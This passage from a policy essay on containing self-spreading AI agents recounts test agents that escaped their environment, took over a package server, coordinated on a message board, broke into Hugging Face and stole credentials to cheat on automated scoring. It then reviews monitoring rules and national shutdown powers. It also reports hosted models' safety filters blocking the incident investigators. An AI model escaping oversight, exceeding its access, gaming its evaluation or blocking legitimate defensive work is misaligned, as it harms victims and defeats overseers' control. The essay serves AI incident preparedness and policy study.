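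On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents kept using the server heavily for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July.

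OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. This time the responders found that the agents had taken control of the server, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the agents found another flaw in the same software. They reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild and at most a day after the tests resumed.

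Later on 8 July the agents set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

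The spread equation leaves out this kind of growth. The agents were recruiting other agents that OpenAI had already started, rather than copying themselves. The group grew from one to more than 50 in hours, while the Toronto agents took a week to reach about 20. If companies run large numbers of agents, an outbreak might gain attackers this way much faster than it gains machines.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, a Saturday. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

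Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion as it happened, but nobody put the signals together, and the alerts did not get the priority they deserved. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, puts the total at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, with 7,677 of them on the Saturday. The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, a little under two and a half days after the first break-in.

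On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

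At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Earlier agents had already broken in and left keys in a readable part of the package server. Agents running on a different unreleased model, in a separate test, had found those keys and used them to make themselves administrators. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys and taken full control of one of the machines that the test environment ran on.

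The investigation led to an account at another company where the agents had been storing files, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials there. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were the attackers. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

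Turning everything off took another nine days. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July. By 23 July it had recorded all work involving the main model's family as shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the model and controlled the research environment that ran it, whereas defenders in an outbreak would be looking for copies on strangers' machines.

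### Why it took so long

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents 55 days after they first accessed the internet in May and nine days after they entered Hugging Face. An unrecognised self-copying outbreak spreading at the Toronto speeds would grow roughly 50 to 150 times larger in nine days.

OpenAI's staff had most of the relevant facts well before July. They had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They wiped it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server, and restarted the tests without addressing the agents' habit of working together. The security team saw this as a broken server with an unauthorised administrator, a familiar problem with a known fix. Researchers who study model behaviour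 might have recognised it as something else, but the incident wasn't obviously their responsibility either.

The decision to continue the run on 27 June had a different cause. The responders knew which test the scanning came from and how the agents were communicating, but they had no agreed rule that these facts meant stopping the run. It probably didn't help that this was a hacking test, where an alert about hacking can look like a sign that everything is working. OpenAI also had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's account that the company's monitoring was inadequate. That seems fair, although on 27 June the monitoring worked and people decided to carry on.

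The delay between 16 and 20 July occurred because two companies were each investigating half of the same event. Hugging Face had a record of what the intruder did but could not see where it came from, because the agents had gone through other companies' services and used innocent people's accounts. OpenAI had the agents' records but wasn't looking for a victim. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July omitted account names, server names and other details that another company could have searched for in its logs. If it had listed even the outside storage account, an AI company checking its network traffic might have found the match the same day.

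On 17 July, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, but it could also have asked whether it was the source. It had reason to, because it was running thousands of hacking agents, some of which had escaped their restrictions twice in the previous two months. Every large AI company could agree in advance to make this check after any reported agent attack, which would take little effort. The check would miss agents running on open-weight models, but it would quickly show whether the companies' own tests were the source.

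When Hugging Face investigated the attack, its staff asked leading hosted models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Organisations that expect to help in an outbreak would be wise to set up such a model beforehand.

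### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Monitoring systems at OpenAI now read the reasoning and actions of its more capable models during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, an alert stopped a run only if somebody decided it was serious enough. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and it plans to write down which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may stop or restart a run.

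The rule would very likely have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed the alert and so could not have called it a false alarm. The rule might have made less difference in late May, when a team saw the behaviour but no alert reached anyone responsible for responding.

OpenAI adds that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test is generous because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The result is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a different kind of incident. Thirty minutes is also short only by the standards of human decision-making, not compared with how fast the agents acted. Between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents captured hundreds of secrets,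 many of them in the first three hours.

A rule like this suits an organisation that started the agents and can stop them with little disruption. If OpenAI pauses a test by mistake, it loses some hours of computing. A hospital that finds an unknown agent on its network can pause only its own systems, and a government that orders networks to disconnect will do damage whether or not the alarm is real. The people making these decisions will want to know more, probably starting with who is behind the agents.

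### Who did it, and whether it matters at first

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials would handle that question in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, held over two months from spring 2025 with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

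In the first half, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are reported around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

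In the first half, participants chose their response according to whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully to deter China from moving elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. For a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation. In every run, some participants therefore called for more investment in tracing AI attacks quickly. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a private channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI.

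The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These were better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents, and probably on AI companies for people who could interpret it.

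The exercise provides limited evidence. All the officials were American, and nobody tested whether their responses would have worked. More importantly, the organisers told participants the answer at the start of the second half. In a real outbreak, officials would have to find it themselves, which might take much longer than a week. The scenario also opened with deaths and crashed vehicles, so participants didn't have to decide whether there was an emergency, which officials would have to do first if an outbreak spread quietly.

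The Hugging Face case suggests separating the several questions that "attribution" covers. Defenders had to know which company was running the model to stop the agents. Identifying the company took a day once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared a few credentials and account names. OpenAI could have ended the tests without knowing why the agents were acting as they did.

The agents' motives took far longer to establish. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the answers to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues reported a different explanation. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's final report still gives more weight to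 the search for answers. The investigation took this long even though the investigators had more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and help from the company that built the model. RAND's participants wanted a psychological analysis of the rogue AI before trying to communicate with it, but in an outbreak they would be unlikely to get one in time to use it.

Governments would still have to judge whether another state had released the agents, and a mistake could be worse than the outbreak. The route an attack takes is weak evidence of who launched it. Tracing the July intrusion by network address would have led to an application the agents had taken over, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The model used is also weak evidence, because people anywhere can run an open-weight model made in China or the United States. It therefore seems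 sensible to start the measures that work against any attacker as soon as there is good evidence of spread, but to require a much higher standard of proof for military responses.

### When to declare an emergency

An emergency declaration would tell companies and network operators to stop treating an incident as a private problem, and would activate any special powers in a country's law. Misbehaviour by an AI agent is too common to be enough to trigger one. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents escaped from sandboxes or tried to cover their tracks, but none of the incidents became an outbreak.

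Self-copying would distinguish an outbreak from these incidents and from the intrusion at Hugging Face. A model running on one captured machine could be the work of an ordinary criminal. The evidence would be much stronger if that copy had itself installed another working copy on a different organisation's machine, because this would show that the process can continue without the people who started it. The table sets out a possible scale, from evidence that should stop one test to evidence that should start an international response.

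| Evidence | Other possible explanations | Response it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of the limits its operator set | A faulty test, or a model cheating on its task | The operator pauses the activity and tells its own security and safety teams |
| An unknown agent is active inside one organisation | A hired security test, or a criminal using AI tools | The victim shares account names and other traces; AI companies check whether the agent is theirs |
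| The same traces turn up at several unrelated organisations | One attacker working through a list of targets | A joint investigation; AI and cloud companies get ready to cut off access |
| A captured machine has installed a working copy somewhere else | An experiment that leaked, or a person guiding each step | An emergency declaration limited to steps that are easy to reverse |
| New infections keep rising, and cutting off known accounts does not stop them | Better detection finding machines infected earlier | A full declaration, with wider disconnection where it would help |

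The first two steps depend on companies disclosing incidents. OpenAI's list of behaviours that will require escalation is a start. It includes agents trying to get around limits, coordinating without permission, and bypassing other companies' security, but it only governs what happens inside OpenAI. As Platformer points out, US law did not require OpenAI to publish nearly as much detail as it did about the July incident. Another company could have closed the incident without telling anyone, and Hugging Face would have kept looking for an unknown attacker.

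Reported infections are a poor measure of growth, because once the news is out, thousands of organisations will start searching and the number will climb even if the agents have stopped spreading. It would be better to count new infections every few hours on a fixed group of monitored machines, including decoys that have no legitimate visitors. Even then, if infections doubled every 30 hours, waiting for two doublings to confirm the trend would take two and a half days and leave four times as many infected machines. This is a good reason to take the easily reversible steps before the trend is certain.

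How sure people should be before acting depends on how much harm the action could do. Suppose a step does harm *C* if the alarm is false and reduces net harm by *B* if the outbreak is real. On average, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real outbreak is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If pausing a test would do 1/99 as much harm in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real outbreak, the chance only has to be above 1%. If disconnecting a region's banks and hospitals would do as much harm in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real outbreak, the chance has to be above 50%. Nobody will know these numbers precisely during an incident, but the formula shows why one threshold for every action would work badly. A threshold low enough to stop a test in time would shut down hospitals several times a year, and raising it enough to protect them would have let the June run continue.

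False alarms can also do harm that outlasts the disruption. Press alarm about Conficker before an uneventful 1 April gave people a reason to ignore the next warning. In two of RAND's four runs, participants worried about public panic. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, and others replied that people might wreck equipment the response needed. The blocked requests at Hugging Face were also false alarms, on a small scale, and they delayed the investigators without hindering the attacker.

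Officials can reduce these drawbacks by stating exactly what they know in the declaration. Hugging Face's first notice said that an AI agent had got into its systems and that the company was still checking whether customer data was affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. The company filled in the details eleven days later. An emergency declaration could likewise list the confirmed infections, name the steps it covers, and expire after a few days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Officials would then find it easier to declare early, because if they were wrong they would only have to let the declaration lapse.

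## Who would coordinate the response and who may give orders

Most bodies set up for cyber crises can only coordinate a response, which means sharing information, agreeing who does what, and checking that it happened. The power to give orders backed by penalties comes mainly from laws written for telephones, exports, crime or natural disasters.

Many of the first steps don't require a government order. AI and cloud companies can cut off customers under their own terms of service, a network operator can usually block traffic that threatens its network, and anyone can unplug their own machine. Government orders matter when a company refuses to act, wants legal protection for cutting off customers, or has to act within the same hour as its competitors. They also matter when nobody can reach the owner of a machine that an agent has taken over.

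AI-specific laws provide little authority to order a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system that is already running. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts this power would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it. None of the 40 covers the servers, chips or electricity that a running agent depends on. General emergency laws, which Perez did not count, can apply to some of this hardware.

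### The United States

The US government forms a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to respond to a serious cyberattack. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. Companies can take part. Each agency keeps its own powers and chain of command, so the group cannot give orders to its members.

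CISA is the national coordinator, but it has no clear authority to direct other departments in a crisis. Andrew Faulhaber considers this a serious gap in his paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, titled *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. He wants a lead organisation with more authority, such as CISA, and a physical operations centre where it would work alongside the FBI, the Energy Department, the military, intelligence agencies and state officials. The centre seems easier to achieve, since it requires rooms and staff but no new legal powers.

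CISA can already give one kind of order, an emergency directive, when a known or reasonably suspected threat poses a substantial risk to a federal agency's information security. The directive can require any lawful action on the agency's computers, including unplugging them. In early 2024, while attackers were exploiting remote-access software made by Ivanti, CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect it. These directives bind civilian federal agencies but not the military, the intelligence agencies, state governments or private companies. They also cover only the security of an agency's own systems, so CISA could order the Energy Department to unplug a server but could not tell it how to help power companies.

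No US law is designed for ordering an AI company to switch off a model. The government used export controls instead on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government.

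Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. The directive shows that the government can get a hosted model switched off within hours, at least when the developer is American and complies. But a rule about foreign users is poorly suited to stopping agents that might be working through stolen American accounts, and it would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

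The president's widest power over networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The section's text in the US Code, *War powers of President* (2010), lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or any "other national emergency". But to close wire facilities, the president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, after one of its committees reported that the military might need to close some facilities "without any delay whatsoever". The US Code still had the same subsections in April 2026.

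If no foreign state were behind an AI agent outbreak, the president could proclaim a national emergency and close mobile phone masts under section 706, but would have no clear authority over the cables that carry most of the agents' traffic. A president who suspected a foreign government could proclaim a threat of war the same day, without first asking a court or Congress, and claim authority over the cables too. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024) overlooks this difference when it describes the tests for masts and cables as similar. No president has used section 706 to close any part of the internet, so nobody knows how judges would apply it to such a closure.

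### Cleaning private machines under a warrant

The FBI can remove malicious software from private machines in the United States without asking the owners first, if a judge approves. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches across the country. The investigation must concern criminal damage to computers in at least five federal court districts. The FBI must show probable cause and make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, which it may do afterwards. The rule covers searching, seizing and copying but doesn't mention deleting software. The Justice Department has treated deleting a malicious program as a way of seizing it.

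The first big test came in 2021, after attackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, to break into tens of thousands of servers. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them send commands to the servers later. On 2 March, Microsoft released a patch that closed the flaws but did not remove existing web shells, and some owners failed to find theirs despite weeks of warnings.

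On 9 April a judge in Texas let the FBI delete the web shells by sending commands through them. The FBI copied each one as evidence before deleting it. The Justice Department announced on 13 April that the operation had removed web shells from hundreds of servers. The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malicious programs, so owners still had to do both. The operation removed only the web shells of one early group of attackers.

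PlugX, a spying program, took longer. The Justice Department attributed the version it targeted to hackers working for the Chinese government. The program could spread on USB drives and kept spreading after its operators had apparently lost interest. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address from which the operators had controlled it. Over the next six months, machines at about 2.5 million addresses contacted Sekoia's server, though there were fewer machines than addresses.

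The PlugX malware had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia and the French police worked out how to send it safely. The FBI tested the command and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It notified the owners through their internet providers. Other countries needed authority under their own laws to do the same.

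Both operations depended on conditions that might not hold for AI agents. The FBI knew exactly what to delete and had a reliable way to send the command, and neither program repaired itself. An agent might use different file names on every machine, leave behind other means of access, or notice the deletion and reinstall itself. A flaw in the agents' shared harness might give investigators a similar way in, but they would first have to find it and show a judge that using it wouldn't damage the machines.

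Getting a warrant could also take too long. The FBI got its Exchange warrant 38 days after Microsoft released the patch, and in that time an outbreak spreading at the Toronto speeds could have reached millions of machines. Judges can approve warrants by telephone within hours, so most of the delay would come from technical work and from deciding to apply. Prosecutors could shorten it by drafting an application in advance.

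Rule 41 also may not cover an outbreak that nobody intended. It requires an investigation into a violation of the computer crime law, which punishes people for certain knowing or intentional acts. This requirement is easy to meet if somebody released the agents. If the agents started copying themselves without anyone intending it, a judge might ask whose crime the FBI was investigating. Congress could settle this with a short amendment.

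### The European Union

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since 2 August 2026. The article calls the order a request, but Perez points out that a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

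The AI Act sets no emergency timetable for using this power. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, and would probably want to evaluate the model, so an order could take weeks. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also long, at two to fifteen days.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists self-replication as one way people could lose control of an AI system. Companies that sign the code promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they judge the risks themselves.

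In the EU, separate bodies handle cyberattacks, and none of them can give orders to companies. National incident response teams exchange technical information through the CSIRTs Network, while senior officials from national cyber agencies coordinate through EU-CyCLONe. In the most serious crises, the Council of the EU can bring governments together to agree on a political response. A Council recommendation of June 2025, known as the Cyber Blueprint, sets out how these bodies should work together.

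NIS2, a 2022 directive, requires EU countries to let their national cyber authorities give binding instructions to essential organisations, including large cloud companies, data centres and network operators. The authority can tell an organisation what it must do to prevent or remedy an incident, and by when. The organisation must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. In an outbreak, NIS2 would probably be more useful than the AI Act, but 27 countries would have to use it at about the same time.

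### The United Kingdom

British ministers have two broad powers that could apply. One, under the Communications Act 2003, lets a minister require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to run a network or communications service. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The power is suited to network operators and would not obviously cover a company that only runs an AI model.

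Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much wider, because it lets ministers make temporary laws. They can use it only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, which can include disruption of communications. The new rules must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious harm. The rules lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. No government used this power in the Act's first twenty years, so officials would be drafting their first emergency regulations under it during an outbreak.

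The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has argued that these laws are inadequate. Its September 2025 report proposed letting the government compel AI companies to share information and restrict access to their models in an emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, its author, told TIME that ministers might pull the existing levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, a February 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone for the same think tank, examines gaps in the government's arrangements for AI systems that escape human control.

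The criticism seems right for hosted models. Emergency regulations could probably reach an AI company's British office, but most leading models run in American data centres under American management. A new British law would have the same difficulty unless the company chose to cooperate.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a partial remedy that Parliament has been considering, would let a minister give national security directions to organisations regulated under the bill, including data centres. An amendment moved in February 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), would have added an explicit power to make them remove, disable or modify hardware and software. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel went further, proposing "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the House of Lords. The bill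 was still in the Lords in late August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

In British emergencies, one government department normally takes the lead, and the Cabinet Office takes over if the crisis is severe enough. The minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department's risk register includes loss of control over AI. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found no body responsible for working out what the departments would need to be able to do together in an AI crisis. The lead department would also have to work through others, because legal powers belong to particular ministers and regulators.

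### China

China's Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in a chosen area to protect national security and public order during a major incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve the restriction. The law requires no court approval and sets no maximum duration. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, before this law existed, the government quickly cut off most of the region's internet access and kept it off for about ten months.

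China has separate rules for AI services. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. Providers of companion chatbots and other services that imitate people must limit or stop the service themselves if they discover a major security threat. Perez observes that the Chinese rules mainly concern the control of information, and several departments share enforcement.

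China has also begun to include AI in its emergency planning. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the government classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and its Emergency Response Law covers every stage from preparation to reconstruction. China therefore has fewer legal obstacles to disconnecting a region than the other three jurisdictions. But the authorities would still have to know which region to disconnect, and agents that also had machines elsewhere would keep running there.

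### Who may order each action

The table lists the most likely route for each action. "Untested" means that nobody has used the power for this purpose.

| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an API | Commerce Department, if export controls apply. Took hours in June 2026 | Commission, under the AI Act. No emergency deadline, probably weeks | Ministers, by emergency regulations, if other laws are inadequate. Perhaps a day; untested | Regulators, if the provider won't correct a violation or the case is serious. No fixed deadline |
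| Halt a data centre | No clear power, except over federal agencies' own systems | National cyber authority, to prevent or remedy an incident. The authority sets the deadline | Ministers, by emergency regulations. Perhaps a day; untested | Government, under general emergency powers. Could be the same day |
| Block traffic | Operators can act at once. President may close wire facilities in a war or threat of war | Operators can act at once to protect their networks. National authority can instruct them | Operators can act at once. Ofcom, if a minister finds it necessary for safety or security | State Council decides or approves, in a major incident. Could be the same day |
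| Clean a private machine | Judge, on probable cause and damage in five or more districts. Hours once the application is ready | National courts or prosecutors, under each country's criminal law. Varies | Police, probably under powers against serious crime. Hours if urgent; untested at this scale | Authorities can order the operator to do it. Rules for remote cleaning are unclear |
| Disconnect a network | President, in a war or threat of war. Same day; untested. CISA can order civilian agencies off within hours or days | National governments, under their own laws. Varies | Ofcom, on a minister's direction, for safety or security. Could be the same day | State Council decides or approves, in a major incident. Could be the same day |

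In the three democracies, governments have clearer authority over the networks than over the companies running the models. For an outbreak that depends on a hosted model, clear authority over the companies would be more useful, because closing one company's accounts would disrupt far fewer people than disconnecting a region.

### Between countries and companies

No international body can order a shutdown, and no treaty obliges a country to switch off agents that are attacking its neighbours. Countries can, however, share information through several existing networks. National incident response teams exchange technical warnings, and police forces in countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep contact points open day and night, mainly to preserve evidence. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents.

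Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would know more about how models behave. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that these institutes cannot compel access or action, and that each works within its own country's jurisdiction.

The newest arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. In it, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

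A detailed alert could still help, as it might have in the Hugging Face case, but a promise to share alerts doesn't settle who must do what after receiving one. That promise is also weakest between the United States and China, where the officials in RAND's exercise most wanted a private channel arranged in advance.

Companies have few agreements with each other about responding to an outbreak. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Perez found no rule that requires the firms involved in running a single agent to cooperate in stopping it, even though one may run the model, another the harness and a third the servers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026,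 recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an organisation can stop agents that it runs itself, and several organisations can agree rules for agents that they allow into a shared system. The open internet has no central authority, so stopping agents there takes collective action. In a modest but useful first agreement, each AI company could promise to answer an emergency request from another within an hour, check the listed accounts, and say whether it had suspended them.

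### The argument over wider powers

In 2010, US Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose temporary measures on the owners of the most critical infrastructure. The measures would have had to be the least disruptive ones that would work, and they would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them. Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch" and feared that a president could use it to silence critics.

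The sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power. A Senate committee report, quoted in *The US government couldn't shut down the internet, right*, concluded that section 706 let the president "shut a network down". The committee had a point, but the power is narrower than this suggests because it requires a war or threat of war. A shutdown power became much harder to defend after the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet during mass protests in January 2011. The senators' new version of the bill, introduced that February, stated that nobody in the government had authority to shut down the internet. Neither bill became law, and section 706 stayed as it was.

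Later proposals tried to limit that section. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, describes a bill that would have allowed a shutdown only in response to an imminent and specific threat. The government would have had to use the least restrictive response, notify congressional leaders within 12 hours, and compensate providers and their customers. A shutdown could not have lasted more than 48 hours unless Congress or its leaders agreed. This bill did not pass either.

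The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 23 July, would give the government power over AI companies instead of networks. Large providers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, or shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill had not become law when Perez described its progress in early October.

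A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply, but the company would have to obey in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Making the company comply first is reasonable in an outbreak, because infections doubling every 30 hours would grow almost fiftyfold if an order had to wait the full seven days.

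The bill's definition of a covered incident is harder to defend. It covers events that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million of damage, but it also covers any case where a model hides an action from a monitoring system. Models already do this often enough that the Secretary could probably find grounds for an order in most months. The bill requires action "proportionate" to the incident, so a small lapse shouldn't lead to a shutdown, but the Secretary would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

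The definition is also too narrow in places. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the government had no power to intervene when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could have answered that the agents had left the test environment. The bill applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a modest open-weight model like the one in the Toronto study, or the cloud companies that might host it.

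Supporters of such powers say the government needs a clear process in place before an emergency, and the improvised order to Anthropic in June strengthens their case. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company might also act sooner if it knew that a lawful order would protect it from claims by its customers.

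Opponents worry that the government could abuse emergency shutdown powers. The Communications Act does not define the terms that trigger section 706, and Brookings cites President Trump's use of emergency or national security claims to impose tariffs and pay for a border wall. A government that can switch off an AI service used by hundreds of millions of people could also do so to punish a company that had annoyed it. Time limits and court review help, but a court may take weeks to reverse a shutdown order that does its harm within a day.

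Mistakes are at least as likely as abuse. Anthropic said that the weakness behind the June order was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Whether or not Anthropic was right, everyone lost access because the order didn't match the controls it had. Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who sounds authorised, attackers can hijack it as easily as responders can halt it.

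It's also unclear how much additional legal power would help. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal authority. Agentic systems showed the reverse pattern, since 30 cases lacked the technical means and only 5 lacked the authority. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an outbreak. They are consistent, though, with the difficulty of finding the machines that run open-weight agents.

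Perez proposes letting the government order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt specified agent activity, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, limit the effect on other users, state the conditions for restarting and expire soon unless renewed. This seems better than a general kill switch or continued improvisation because officials could act quickly against named accounts and servers, while disconnecting whole networks would fall under a separate law with a stricter test.

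*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests dividing the powers by the cause of the incident instead. Accidental failures would set off circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and are easy to reset, while a hostile AI would call for steps that senior officials authorise one by one. Defenders may not know for days which they are facing, so it would be more practical to divide the powers by how easily people can reverse each action. A company could then suspend an account automatically whatever the cause, but only a minister or president could disconnect a region.

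### Contacts, communications and rehearsals

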